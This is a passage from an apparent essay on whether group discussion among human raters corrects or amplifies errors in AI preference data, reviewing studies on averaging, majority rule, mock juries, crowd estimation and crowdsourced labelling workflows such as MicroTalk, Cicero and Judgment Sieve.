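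The simulated errors were mostly faulty reasoning and irrelevant influences. The method could reduce the weight of an error even if nearly every rater shares it, provided that the judge does not. There is a real risk that a language model judge would share it, because language models pick up biases from human text and human feedback. Measurement bias would be harder to correct, because Anna's vote for the more thorough answer involves no bad reasoning for a judge to find.

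Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting an AI system overrule explicit feedback risks paternalism, but they defend it for biases that decades of psychological experiments have documented. Their defence is strongest for questions with a right answer, and most of their questions had one. But the raters would never learn that the system had stopped counting their votes.

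## What group discussion does to individual errors

Clara will keep believing in the six-gram limit until someone corrects her, which nobody will do if she works alone. A group might include someone who knows the right limit. But a group can also be more accurate than its individual members even if nobody learns anything, because careless errors tend to cancel when a developer combines several ratings. Discussion should therefore be credited only with any improvement beyond what combining the ratings achieves.

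### What averaging removes

Suppose three raters score an answer that deserves 50 points out of 100. Each score contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 15 points. Each rater also adds 10 points because the answer is long. The random errors partly cancel, so the average of the three scores has a standard deviation of 15/√3, or about 8.7 points. But averaging leaves the 10-point error unchanged, because all three raters share it.

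The expected squared error is the variance of the noise plus the square of the bias. For one rater it is 225 + 100 = 325, for three it is 75 + 100 = 175, and for a hundred it is about 2 + 100 = 102. With a hundred raters, almost all the remaining error is shared, meaning that most raters make it in the same direction.

Discussion could shrink the 10-point error, which averaging can't do. But it could also make averaging less effective at reducing noise. If raters picked up one another's mistakes, so that any two raters' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the noise in the average of three would be about 12.2 points instead of 8.7.

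### From three opinions to one answer

Most preference data consist of choices, and a group can turn its members' choices into one answer in several ways. In 1973 the psychologist James Davis proposed describing a group by its social decision scheme, a rule that gives the probability of each group answer for each possible split among the members' starting views. In *Bias in Judgment*, Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996) used such schemes to ask whether groups are more biased than individuals.

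In a group of three raters, each might independently have a 0.3 chance of being right. Under majority rule, the group adopts the answer that most members start with. Under "truth wins", one member with the right answer is enough to persuade the others.

| Members right at the start | Probability | Majority rule | Truth wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.3³ = 0.027 | right | right |
| Two | 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.189 | right | right |
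| One | 3 × 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.441 | wrong | right |
| None | 0.7³ = 0.343 | wrong | wrong |

Suppose three raters judge independently, and each has a 0.3 chance of being right. Under majority rule, the group is right with probability 0.027 + 0.189 = 0.216, which is worse than a single rater. Under a "truth wins" rule, the group is wrong only if nobody started with the right answer, so it is right with probability 1 − 0.343 = 0.657. If each rater has a 0.6 chance of being right, the group's probability of being right is 0.648 under majority rule and 0.936 under truth wins.

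Kerr and colleagues also consider groups in which every view with at least one supporter has an equal chance of prevailing. Such a group would be right with probability 0.342 in the first case and 0.576 in the second. People who care little about the answer and want to get along might decide this way, and they could include raters hurrying through a batch.

A developer can get the majority-rule figures without discussion by collecting three separate ratings and counting the votes. That vote is a fairer benchmark for a discussion group than the average lone rater. If discussion only leads the minority to give in, the group will reach the same answer as the vote but cost more.

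Much therefore depends on when truth wins. Kerr and colleagues take four conditions for this from the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis. The members must share a way of judging answers and have enough information to find the right one. They must be able to recognise the right answer when someone presents it. Whoever favours it must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

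A rater with the paracetamol leaflet could easily meet these conditions, though being paid per task would weaken the rater's motive to argue. Two raters comparing condolence letters may not share a way of judging kindness. On questions like that, including many aesthetic, political and ethical ones, groups usually behave as if they followed some version of majority rule.

What counts as a demonstration also depends on what the group already accepts. Kerr and colleagues give the example of Galileo's inquisitors, who took it as settled that everything revolved around the Earth, despite what he could show them about Jupiter's moons. Three raters who all believe that experts write confidently could find Ben's argument from tone convincing. Similarly, if the instructions define "better", a colleague can point to the definition to show Anna that she misread the word. Otherwise, the group may settle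 on thoroughness, and all its members will then misreport in the same direction.

### Why the same bias can grow or shrink

Kerr and colleagues use these schemes to show how a group could enlarge a bias in one case and shrink it in another, even if its members behaved the same way in both. Suppose that newspaper coverage, which jurors should ignore, adds ten percentage points to the share of jurors who would convict. In a closely balanced case it might raise that share from 45% to 55%, and in a weak case from 5% to 15%. Majority rule turns these ten points into very different gaps between groups:

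| Who decides | Balanced case | Gap | Weak case | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One juror | 45% → 55% | 10 points | 5% → 15% | 10 points |
| Group of three | 42.5% → 57.5% | 15 points | 0.7% → 6.1% | 5 points |
| Group of eleven | 37% → 63% | 27 points | 0% → 0.3% | 0.3 points |

A few extra votes often change the majority when raters are evenly split, but almost never when an answer has little support. So if a polished style gained an answer the votes of ten more raters in every hundred, majority rule would do the most harm on closely contested pairs of answers, which are also the pairs a developer would be most tempted to send to a discussion group.

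Martin Kaplan and Lynn Miller's mock-jury experiment, published in 1978, shows how hard it is to tell this effect from real correction. Jurors saw a re-enacted trial in which either the defence lawyer or the prosecutor behaved obnoxiously. Before discussion, they judged the defendant guiltier when the defence lawyer was obnoxious. After ten minutes of discussion in juries of twelve, that bias was no longer significant.

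Kaplan thought that because jurors talk mostly about the evidence, it comes to outweigh their personal reactions. Kerr and colleagues point out that majority rule alone would predict the same result. Kaplan and Miller had made the evidence either strong or weak, so most jurors already leaned one way, and discussion pushed them further in that direction. If Kaplan is right, discussion reduces irrelevant influences in most cases. If majority rule explains the result, discussion would leave those influences unchanged in close cases, or would strengthen them.

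The experiments available in 1996 did not settle whether groups are more or less biased than individuals. Kerr and colleagues found fewer than 30 studies that compared the two, covering 15 kinds of bias, seven of which had only one study each. Groups enlarged biases somewhat more often than they reduced them, but no pattern held throughout. The results closest to measurement bias concern preference reversals, in which people favour one option when asked one way and another option when asked differently. Groups were more prone than individuals to some of these reversals and less prone to others.

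The theory can accommodate such a mixture almost too easily, because if researchers infer the decision scheme from a group's results, the scheme will fit those results whatever they are. Researchers can test the theory only when they have reason to expect a particular scheme beforehand, as with puzzles whose answers one person can prove to another.

### Problems with a demonstrable answer

The best-known case is the card puzzle from the Nairobi experiment, which psychologists call the Wason selection task. The puzzle's rule is that every even number has a green back. A member who sees why the brown card matters can ask the others what would follow if it had an even number on its other side. The rule would then be false, and anyone can see that without special knowledge.

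David Moshman and Molly Geil gave a version of this task to students in 1998. About 9% of those who worked alone solved it, compared with roughly 75% of groups of five or six. Later studies found smaller but still large gains. Maciejovsky and Budescu reported success rates of 9% for individuals and 50% for groups in 2007, and Mercier and colleagues reported 20% and 63% in 2016.

Moshman and Geil's groups did even better than truth wins would predict. If 9% of people can solve the puzzle alone, the chance that a group of six contains at least one of them is 1 − 0.91⁶, or about 43%. Some groups must have worked out an answer that no member had at the start. This is strong evidence that discussion can correct faulty reasoning, which counting votes could not have done here.

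A rater who compares two proofs or two pieces of code faces a similar problem, though developers now leave many such comparisons to software.

Group discussion does not always correct errors in logic, however. In *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso asked Argentinian undergraduates to judge whether arguments were valid. People tend to accept a bad argument if they believe its conclusion, such as "All dogs are animals, some animals bark, so some dogs bark." In the first study, with 239 students, groups did better overall but not significantly better on the invalid arguments. Invalid arguments matter most for a rater who agrees with a chatbot's conclusion and has to notice that its reasoning fails.

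Groups can even argue their members out of the right answer. Kerr and colleagues reproduce results from Scott Tindale and co-workers on the conjunction error, which is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, such as thinking that a stranger is more likely to be a banker who plays chess than to be a banker. The researchers recorded how many members of each four-person group avoided the error before discussion, and then what the group did.

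| Members who avoided the error alone | Number of cases | Groups that avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 16 | 63% |
| Three | 65 | 42% |
| Two | 166 | 31% |
| One | 189 | 27% |
| None | 131 | 10% |

Groups got it wrong more than half the time even when three of their four members had started out right. Across all 567 cases, members avoided the error 34% of the time before discussion, while their groups avoided it about 27% of the time. Probability theory gives a definite answer, just as logic does for the cards, but the wrong answer makes a better story. A vivid, detailed answer from a chatbot might have the same advantage over a correct but plain one.

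### Chess moves

Chess problems are closer to rating work in that the options differ by degrees. Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues (2026), in *DELICHESS*, recruited people with basic chess skills through Prolific and asked each to choose one of five possible moves in each of three positions. Groups of two to five then discussed the positions in a text chat, and each member chose again privately. A chess program ranked the moves, and the best earned 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on.

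The average score rose from 0.473 to 0.552, but only 157 of the 321 discussions raised the group's score, while 114 lowered it and 50 left it unchanged. In 52 discussions, the best move went from a minority choice to the most popular one. In 60 others, at least one person started with the best move, but the group ended up favouring a different one.

Growing agreement was a poor sign that discussion had helped. Of the discussions that left a larger share of members choosing the same move, 143 raised the score and 102 lowered it. A developer who kept only the pairs on which discussion had produced agreement would keep many mistakes.

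How easily players can prove that a move is right could explain part of the pattern. Groups gained most on tactical positions, where a player can often prove a point by listing forced moves and replies. Endgames also reward exact calculation, but the gain there was too small to distinguish from zero on this measure, so the explanation is far from complete. Groups also gained more when their members' solo performance varied more. Starting with different moves had no detectable effect by itself, which fits the idea that a group needs a member who is right.

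In 19 discussions, the group's favourite move was better than any its members had first chosen. These discussions tended to be longer, with more reasoning, more hedged claims and less early agreement. Telling raters to hold off on agreeing may therefore help, but the sample is small and nobody assigned groups to talk this way.

Zhu and colleagues had no comparison group that reconsidered the positions alone, so some of the average gain may come from a second look. A session covered three positions in about 19 minutes and involved 3.4 people on average, so discussion took roughly 21 person-minutes of paid time per position, not counting the solo choices. Chess answers can also be checked afterwards with a program, but with two explanations of a historical event, a developer might never find out which groups had recovered the better answer and which had lost it.

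### Facts that only one member knows

In the card puzzle, everyone sees the whole problem, but raters of a long answer may each check a different part, leaving no one with all the relevant facts. Psychologists study this situation with hidden profiles, in which the experimenter divides information among group members so that the best option looks worse to each of them than it would if they pooled what they knew.

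Suppose answer X has three merits and each of three raters has noticed a different one. Answer Y has two merits, and all three raters have noticed both. Each rater sees two merits in Y and one in X, so all three prefer Y. If they pooled what they knew, they would see three merits in X and two in Y, and would prefer X.

Discussion lets raters share what they know, but a fact known to only one of them is less likely to come up. If each rater who knows of a merit has an even chance of mentioning it, a merit that all three know will come up with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, while a merit that only one knows will come up half the time. If response X has three merits that are each known to only one rater, the group will hear about all three in one discussion out of eight. Starting preferences make this worse if raters mainly bring up facts that support the answer they already favour.

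In *Group decision making*, Collins describes a study by Garold Stasser and William Titus in which groups chose a student-government president. When every member had all the information, groups chose the best candidate 83% of the time. When the information was split so that each member's share favoured a worse candidate, groups rarely chose the best one, although their members together had all the information they needed.

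Missing information is the fault that discussion seems best suited to correct, but here discussion fails to correct it. Everyone starts out in agreement, so the group has no obvious reason to keep talking. A rating form could help by asking each person to list what they checked and found before anyone states a preference. This would help most with answers too long for one rater to verify, such as a research report with dozens of claims.

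### Framing and anchoring

A group whose members have all read the same wording also lacks the other wording. In the disease problem, a group whose members have all read about deaths may never think to describe the programmes by lives saved. Kerr and colleagues list experiments with opposite results. McGuire and colleagues found in 1987 that discussion strengthened the framing effect, while Neale and colleagues found in 1986 that discussion weakened it.

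Whether groups appear to reduce a bias can depend on how researchers measure it. Suppose that in a risk-loving population, 85% of people choose a gamble when the options are worded as losses and 75% when they are worded as gains. Groups of eleven deciding by majority rule would choose the gamble 99.7% and 97% of the time. The gap between the wordings shrinks from ten percentage points to about three, so a test that compares wordings would show less bias. But if unbiased people would split evenly between two options of equal expected value, the groups are further from that standard than the individuals were.

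In James Druckman's 2004 experiments, the effect of framing largely disappeared when participants discussed a problem with people who had read the opposite version, but was more likely to survive in groups whose members had all read the same version. The same principle would apply if half of a rating group saw the two answers in one order and half in the reverse order, or if the instructions asked some members which answer was better and others which was worse.

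However, mixed groups may not have overcome the framing effect by reasoning. If one wording pushes people towards caution and the other towards risk, members who compromise will end up making similar choices. Compromise would still help remove an irrelevant influence that has two equal and opposite versions. It would not cancel the effects of tone and length in this way, because every member of the group reads the same answers.

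Anchors raise a similar problem. If all members see the same irrelevant number before they estimate a quantity, their estimates lean the same way and discussion gives them little reason to correct it. Glen Whyte and James Sebenius reported in 1997 that groups relied on such numbers about as much as individuals did. Discussion can also create an anchor when the first speaker announces a score. Having everyone record a private score beforehand at least preserves ratings that the first speaker didn't influence.

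### Mock juries and harsher awards

Studies of jury awards show what discussion does when no member can prove that an answer is right. *Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000), the largest such study, reported on more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 people eligible for jury service. The jurors first judged privately how much a company should pay as punishment for injuring someone, then deliberated in groups of six.

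The juries' awards were systematically higher than the median award their members had favoured beforehand. Sunstein and colleagues call this a severity shift and attribute it to a rhetorical asymmetry, in which arguments for a higher award persuade people more than arguments for a lower one. Discussion can therefore create a shared error, or at least a shared shift, that was absent from the first judgements. Something similar could happen when raters discuss harm scores, because it may be easier to argue that an answer could hurt someone than that it is probably fine.

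The results were different when jurors used a bounded scale to rate how severely to punish the defendant. Deliberation raised high ratings and lowered low ones, which resembles the effect of majority rule. This is the closer parallel to preference data, which usually come from short scales.

Majority rule in groups can strengthen the preference a reward model learns, even if nobody learns anything about the answers. If 60% of individual raters prefer answer A, the Bradley–Terry formula puts its score ln(60/40), or about 0.41, above the score of B. Groups of three that follow majority rule would choose A about 65% of the time, which would raise the gap by about half, to 0.61.

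Deliberation also made dollar awards less predictable, even though combining six judgements ought to cancel some of the noise. One extreme member barely affects a median, but when a jury drifts towards its highest figures, its award depends heavily on who holds them. Replacing a juror who wanted $500,000 with one who wants $5 million may not change the median of the six at all, but it could raise the verdict sharply.

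The dollar scale caused part of the problem. The same three researchers had reported in 1998 that people largely agreed on how severely to punish a defendant but disagreed widely about the dollar amount. Much of the noise therefore arose when jurors converted their judgements into dollars, and discussion did not remove it. A clearer scale would be a more direct remedy, as it is for Anna.

### The case for keeping raters apart

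If discussion can spread errors, keeping raters apart may seem safer. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) make a strong case for this in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They put 144 students in Zurich in separate cubicles, twelve per session, and asked them six questions about geography and crime, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for close estimates. Between rounds, the students saw the average of the twelve estimates, all twelve estimates, or no estimates.

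Seeing other people's estimates made the students' answers much more alike but did not significantly reduce the group's collective error. The students also became more confident. Such confidence also seems common in groups that talk. Collins cites a study by Janet Sniezek and Rebecca Henry in which 98% of participants believed their group's judgements were in the more accurate half.

People can agree more without their average becoming more accurate, as an identity used by Lorenz and colleagues shows. The squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose the truth is 50 and three people say 45, 60 and 75. Their squared errors average 250 and the variance is 150, so the squared error of their mean is 100. If they move to 55, 60 and 65, their squared errors average about 117 and the variance falls to about 17, but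 the squared error of their mean is still 100. The individuals are more accurate on average, but the truth now lies outside the range of their answers.

Even the independent estimates contained shared error. A few enormous guesses distorted the ordinary average, so Lorenz and colleagues used the geometric mean, which gives such guesses less influence. It fell below the truth on all six questions, by between 12% and 55%. Results improved slightly in the condition where people saw the ordinary average, possibly because seeing it raised some estimates that were too low. Social influence can therefore help when the displayed figure happens to pull estimates toward the truth.

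The students in the Zurich experiment could see each other's estimates but could not explain them. *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (2015), a reply to Lorenz and colleagues, calls their result surprising because earlier work had found that feedback improved accuracy, whether it was statistics or arguments. For preference data, the experiment is a good model of an interface that displays other raters' scores, but it provides little evidence about a conversation in which Clara could ask why someone thinks the limit is four grams.

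### Many small debates

Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, tested such conversations on a live audience of 5,180 people. A speaker asked eight questions about quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and people wrote their estimates alone. They then formed groups of five and had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight again.

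Averaging the answers of four groups gave an error 49% smaller than averaging the first estimates of 1,400 individuals. The error in people's own revised estimates also fell, by 31% on average. A second chance to think does not explain these improvements, because on the four questions that nobody discussed, averaging the second estimates reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%.

The groups' agreed answers were less biased than the average of their members' first estimates. This result matters most for shared error, because averaging cannot reduce it. The statistical evidence is modest (p = 0.03) and comes from only the 280 groups, out of roughly a thousand, that gave complete answers. Those groups may have been more diligent than the rest.

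Navajas and colleagues checked whether the groups had just applied a simple rule, such as taking the median or following the most confident member. None of the seven rules they simulated was as accurate as the groups. When they repeated the experiment with 100 people in a laboratory, participants said that sharing arguments had contributed most to their decisions. Participants may have described their own reasoning too favorably, but a minute is enough to exchange a useful reason. For example, if the question is how tall a building is, one member might estimate the height of a floor and another the number of floors. In later experiments, groups told to break a question into parts like this did better than groups told to combine their guesses.

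The contrast with the Zurich experiment suggests that discussion helps when people can share reasons as well as numbers about a matter of fact. But the two experiments also used different questions, groups and measures, so conversation may not explain the whole difference. General-knowledge questions resemble the factual part of rating an AI answer, and the benefit applies to errors caused by missing information. The experiment doesn't show whether a group could settle which of two poems is better.

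In the live audience, group answers were more accurate than separate estimates only when the researchers combined several groups that had not heard one another. One group's answer was no more accurate than the average of five separate estimates, and two groups' answers combined were no more accurate than the average of ten. Discussion made estimates more alike within groups and less alike between them, so the errors of independent groups could still cancel.

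Taking each revised estimate from a different group reduced the error by a further 26% on average, for the same number of estimates. A developer running discussions would therefore do better to have several small groups discuss each pair of answers than one large panel. Counting the final ratings from a five-person group as five independent votes would also overstate the evidence, because those ratings came out of the same conversation. If the developer records each rater's group and first private rating, they can correct for this later.

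## Experiments in which crowd workers discuss labels

The experiments closest to a deliberative rating protocol come from crowd work, in which people earn small sums by sorting short texts into categories. Workers answered alone, exchanged arguments and answered again. The researchers often knew the right labels, so they could check whether discussion had made the answers more accurate. But most of the measured gains come from a single task with official rules, and few comparisons of chatbot answers have similar rules.

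### One counterargument

In that task, workers read a sentence and decide whether it shows that a certain person has lived in a certain place. Under the guidelines, working in a city doesn't count as living there, but holding national office does count as living in the country. Workers must also ignore anything they know that isn't in the sentence. One sentence was about Bush and his secretary of state showing little interest in pressing for a compromise. One worker argued that a man with a secretary of state must be the American president, who holds national office and so lives in the country. Another recalled living through Bush's presidency, which the guidelines don't allow as evidence.

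*MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) divided the work into three small tasks. Workers first read the guidelines and had to answer at least three of five test questions correctly. They marked a claim true or false in the Assess task, wrote a reason for their answer in the Justify task, and read one argument for the opposite answer in the Reconsider task, where they could switch. To save money, the full system requested a reason only if it had no argument yet for that worker's answer.

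The researchers compared 51 workers who only assessed ten difficult sentences with 116 who did all three tasks. The first group was right 59% of the time. The second was right 66% of the time before reading anyone else's argument and 71% afterward, so writing a reason may have helped more than the counterargument did. Some of the gain could also have come from careless workers quitting the longer version. Writing reasons did little to reduce framing effects when students worked alone, perhaps because they had no rule to check a reason against.

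Counterarguments can also do harm. In an early prototype, bad arguments led almost as many workers to abandon a right answer as good arguments led to correct a wrong one. The researchers then wrote the arguments themselves. Workers changed their answers 46% of the time after reading these, compared with 20% after reading other workers' arguments, but the changes were no more likely to be corrections. Accuracy was higher with the researchers' arguments (80% against 71%), though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

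Drapeau and colleagues therefore looked for "discerning" workers, whose written reasons scored as complex on a reading-level formula. These workers went from 63% to 78% after reconsidering. The researchers had previously tried filtering workers with law-school admission questions, without success, and tested the formula on data they had already collected. *Cicero* reports that the same filter had little effect in pilot studies.

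With the filter, MicroTalk reached 84% accuracy on 20 sentences. A simulation with the same budget for independent answers reached 64%, even with a statistical method that gives more weight to reliable workers. Adding workers beyond the first three or four barely improved the simulation's accuracy, because most people made the same mistake on many of these sentences. However, the budget counted only the three jobs, not the cost of training workers and rejecting the less discerning ones.

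The choice of sentences is also a weakness. Drapeau and colleagues took the sentences that earlier workers had found hardest and kept only those whose right answer was "true", so anything that made workers more likely to say "true" would have looked like better reasoning. The system showed counterarguments to people on both sides, so it wasn't simply pushing everyone in one direction, but a mixture of true and false claims would have been a better test.

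### Live argument

*Cicero* replaced MicroTalk's single counterargument with a live chat between two workers who had given different answers.

Its workers had much more training. They learned the rules through practice questions with feedback and had to pass a quiz, which they could retake once. They also practised recognising good arguments by choosing the best of several justifications and reading what was wrong with the others. Each rule had a short name, such as "NonCountry", so that workers could cite it quickly in a chat. Workers then had to get three more questions right before starting the main task.

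Each worker answered every question in a batch alone, and wrote a reason for each answer, before discussing any of the questions. The software then paired workers who disagreed and started their chat by showing both workers' reasons. The chat had no turn limit, and either worker could end it. No pair discussed the same question twice.

On 23 difficult questions about where people had lived, live discussion raised the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points. A reconstruction of MicroTalk on the same software raised it by 6.8 points (p = 0.014). The original MicroTalk workers gained a similar five points between writing a reason and giving a final answer, so the reconstruction was probably a fair comparison. The samples were small, with 38 workers in the live condition, spread over three batches of questions, and 12 in the reconstruction.

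The second task was a word puzzle based on the board game Codenames. Workers had to find the one word in a list that was related to a positive clue but to none of the negative ones. In a training example, the candidates are "business", "card" and "knot", the positive clues are "suit" and "tie", and the negative clues are "corporation" and "speed". "Business" is too close to "corporation", and a knot is a unit of speed, so the answer is "card". Real puzzles had seven to ten candidates, too many to rule out one by one in a prepared counterargument.

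Accuracy on these puzzles rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. With 12 workers and seven puzzles, that is 56 right answers out of 84 before discussion and 83 afterwards. No comparison group reconsidered the puzzles alone, so some of the gain may have come from taking a second look. The researchers had written each puzzle to have one best answer and checked with pilot testers that the arguments against the other words were convincing. A worker who saw the answer could therefore prove it to the others, which is the condition under which the right answer prevails in a group. Workers also earned an extra 25 cents for holding the right answer at the end of a discussion.

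Workers averaged about six discussions each on the puzzles and could carry an answer from one partner to the next. One told a partner that "window" had seemed right until someone else explained why "bridge" was better. This spreads good answers efficiently, but it would also spread a persuasive mistake.

The researchers also read the transcripts to find out why people had changed their answers:

| Reason for changing an answer | Where people lived | Word puzzles |
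|---|---|---|
| Learned something about the rules of the task | 18% | 17% |
| Agreed on what something in the question meant | 3% | 28% |
| Found the partner's argument convincing | 79% | 55% |

The first row applies to Anna, who misread "better" as "more thorough". A colleague who had read the instructions properly could correct her in one message, though the lesson may not last. On new questions that workers later answered alone, those who had discussed were right 73.9% of the time, compared with 69.3% after one-shot arguments and 66.7% after no arguments. The differences were not statistically significant, so a developer should not assume that a few discussions will train raters for the rest of a job.

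### Disputes about facts and disputes about sarcasm

Both systems relied on the assumption that every question had a right answer. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) did not assume this in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*. They used 40 sentences about where people had lived or died and 40 Amazon reviews. Earlier workers had split almost evenly on whether each review was sarcastic.

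The procedure had four stages, which began an hour apart and took about 15 minutes each:

1. Each worker labelled ten texts alone, highlighted the evidence and stated how confident they were. They also predicted whether other people would agree, and if not, why.
2. The software formed groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. Members used pseudonyms, and each had to post at least one comment in a shared chat.
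3. The group returned for a second round of comments. Each member then privately chose one of the two labels or a third option, "irresolvable", and named the sources of the disagreement.
4. Members saw one another's final choices and explained why the group had or hadn't agreed.

Workers with few disputes to discuss labelled extra texts instead, so they could not shorten the job by guessing what everyone else would say. The bonus scheme was less neutral, because it offered 50 cents for each case on which the whole group chose the correct verdict. One holdout would cost the others their bonus, which gave workers a reason to give in even when they could choose "irresolvable".

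Of the 316 workers who took part, 78% finished all four stages. The researchers removed groups that had lost too many members and analysed the remaining 308 groups, a third of which had shrunk to two people with opposing views.

On the factual task, workers' final labels were significantly more accurate after discussion than before. Accuracy did not detectably improve in two small comparison groups, one of 24 workers who reconsidered their answers alone and one of 26 who reconsidered after seeing who disagreed with them. These comparisons, which the chess study lacked, are useful evidence that the arguments themselves helped. However, the researchers left "irresolvable" verdicts out of the accuracy score. If workers used that verdict mainly on cases they would have got wrong, accuracy would rise without anyone correcting a mistake. The test also covered only the 25 sentences with official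 answers, and accuracy on sarcasm could not be scored.

Workers did disagree more about sarcasm. The average split was about as uneven as 72 to 28 on the reviews and 85 to 15 on the sentences. Yet disputes about sarcasm were no harder to resolve. The paper does not give the share resolved on each task, but in its statistical model, sarcasm cases were slightly more likely to end in agreement, by a margin that could be chance. The reasons for disagreeing mattered more than the task:

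| Source of disagreement, as workers saw it after discussion | Effect on reaching agreement | Effect on whether the agreed answer was right (factual task only) |
|---|---|---|
| The case is a matter of taste | much less likely | none detected |
| People define the category differently | less likely | none detected |
| The text contains conflicting evidence | less likely | none detected |
| The text lacks context | none detected | more likely right |
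| The case needs an expert | none detected | more likely wrong |
| People missed a detail | none detected | none detected |

For a group with an even chance of agreeing when nobody names any of these sources, the model's estimated chance of agreement falls to about 10% if every member calls the case subjective, and to about 19% if every member blames either differing definitions or conflicting evidence. But workers named these sources after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to settle it. The researchers also chose the model's variables by an automatic search for the best fit, which tends to make chance patterns look more reliable than they are.

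When context was missing, some workers guessed at facts outside the sentence even though the rules told them not to, and a colleague only had to remind them of the rule. When a case needed an expert, groups could still agree, but they were more likely to agree on the wrong answer. Three raters who all misremembered the paracetamol limit would be in the same position.

Groups in which one person did most of the writing agreed more often, and when they agreed on the factual task, they were more often right. Schaekermann and colleagues found this surprising, since organisers of discussions usually try to give everyone equal time. Perhaps a worker who saw the answer explained it and the others had little to add, while difficult cases led to longer and more even exchanges.

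Among 136 groups that started with two people against one, about half ended up unanimously on the majority's side. The researchers conclude that their procedure discouraged groupthink, which is too generous because the other half includes both groups that stayed divided and groups that the dissenter persuaded. The result could have been the same even if dissenters almost never persuaded anyone.

### Experts around a table

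Experts may do better when a case needs expertise. In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues asked three certified sleep technologists to assign one of five stages of sleep to each 30-second stretch of eight recordings. Working alone, the technologists disagreed on 29% of 1,920 stretches. They then met to discuss 30 of the disputed ones, with no time limit and no obligation to agree.

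The three technologists reached unanimous decisions on all 30 cases and never called one irresolvable. Their decisions often differed from what a majority vote would have given (kappa 0.54). One technologist's original labels matched the final decisions no better than chance would predict (kappa 0.02), while the other two had kappas of 0.63 and 0.50. The discussion clearly did more than let a majority outvote a minority, but these results don't show that the new labels were better. A specialist quoted in the paper points out that nobody knows the true stage of sleep, and that aggregating expert opinions is the only way to approximate it.

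Some of the disagreements had causes that did not call for persuasion. The technologists had set their screens to different vertical scales, so the same brain wave looked larger to one than to another. Some had gone through a recording twice and learned the patient's typical patterns, while others had gone through it only once. In three of the 30 cases, agreeing on an earlier stretch of the recording automatically settled the next one. Other stretches contained two stages of sleep, but the form allowed only one. Raters who must choose between two equally good answers have much the same problem.

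Doctors have also discussed cases to produce the answers for testing AI systems. Krause and co-workers, whose study the sleep paper summarises, found that doctors who discussed photographs of the retina identified substantially more cases of eye disease than a majority vote did. They also found that discussing a small part of a dataset was enough to improve model tuning. The *Cicero* team similarly thinks that, for ordinary training data, it may be cheaper to collect more noisy labels and save argument for difficult test sets and high-stakes decisions. Collecting more labels makes sense when errors are random, but not when most labellers share them.

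### Turning discussion into instructions

A discussion about one item can also help workers label other items if it produces a rule. Chen and Zhang (2023) built a workflow on this idea in *Judgment Sieve*. They also tried to avoid wasting discussion on items that people find unclear because information is missing.

Raters in this system mark a range of acceptable scores instead of a single one. A wide range means the rater finds the item ambiguous, and ranges in different places mean the raters disagree. Suppose one rater accepts anything from 0.2 to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and another accepts 0.3 to 0.7. Their ranges are 0.2 and 0.4 wide, so the item's ambiguity is the average width, 0.3. The second range covers half of the first, while a range of that width placed at random would cover 0.4 of it on average, so the first rater's agreement is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The same calculation for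 the second rater gives 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05. The item's disagreement score is the negative of the average agreement, or −0.075, which means the raters agree slightly more than expected by chance.

Highly ambiguous items get more context. Items with high disagreement go to a separate group of two or three people, who discuss them and must write a guideline for settling similar cases. New raters then use the extra context or the new guidelines.

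When Chen and Zhang tried this, raters scored 50 word pairs for similarity and 50 online comments for toxicity. The context for a word pair was an example sentence for each word, and the context for a comment was the comment it replied to. In the most ambiguous 10% of items, context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. In the 10% with the most disagreement, the guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments.

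A tenth of 50 is only five items, and each had about five raters per condition. Items also reach the top of such a list partly by chance, so some of them would have moved back towards the average if new raters had scored them unchanged. No group did this, so the best substitute is to check how the same items responded to the remedy meant for the other problem. Context did not significantly reduce disagreement on the disputed items, and guidelines did not significantly reduce ambiguity on the unclear ones, which suggests that chance was not the whole explanation.

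Across all 50 items, the guidelines had no significant effect on either measure, and the averages rose slightly. This is possibly because the rules were too narrow or too vague. One rule for word pairs said that opposites such as "light" and "dark" count as similar, which settles only a few cases. Another said that condescending comments are likely to be toxic, but raters could still disagree about which comments are condescending.

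Under a third rule, statements about policies rather than people did not count as toxic. A few Mechanical Turk workers made this policy decision during a paid session. A developer who adopted the rule would get more uniform ratings, but the new raters would be following it whatever they thought. If the developer wants to know what the public thinks is toxic, such a rule creates measurement bias.

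### Why agreement is not accuracy

*Judgment Sieve* measures uncertainty, which it explicitly distinguishes from error. Suppose two raters both place an abusive comment between 0.1 and 0.2 for toxicity because neither recognises the insult. Their ranges overlap completely, so their agreement is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, close to the maximum. If someone explained the insult to one of them, the ratings would become more accurate, but agreement would fall sharply.

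Something similar happened with the words "bank" and "money". The example sentence for "bank" described a man sitting on a river bank, and raters' ranges widened. Before reading it, they had probably all been thinking of the same kind of bank. The context made the results worse by the study's own measure, but Chen and Zhang reasonably count the change as an improvement because the pair is ambiguous.

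Researchers can show that discussion has reduced error only if they have a standard that doesn't depend on what the group decides. Official rules provided one for the sentences about where people lived. Preference data can have one too if the raters' job is to extend the designers' judgement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* cites a 2020 project on summarising text whose researchers defined a good summary "according to our judgments". They could have scored a discussion by how much closer it brought the raters' choices to the researchers' own.

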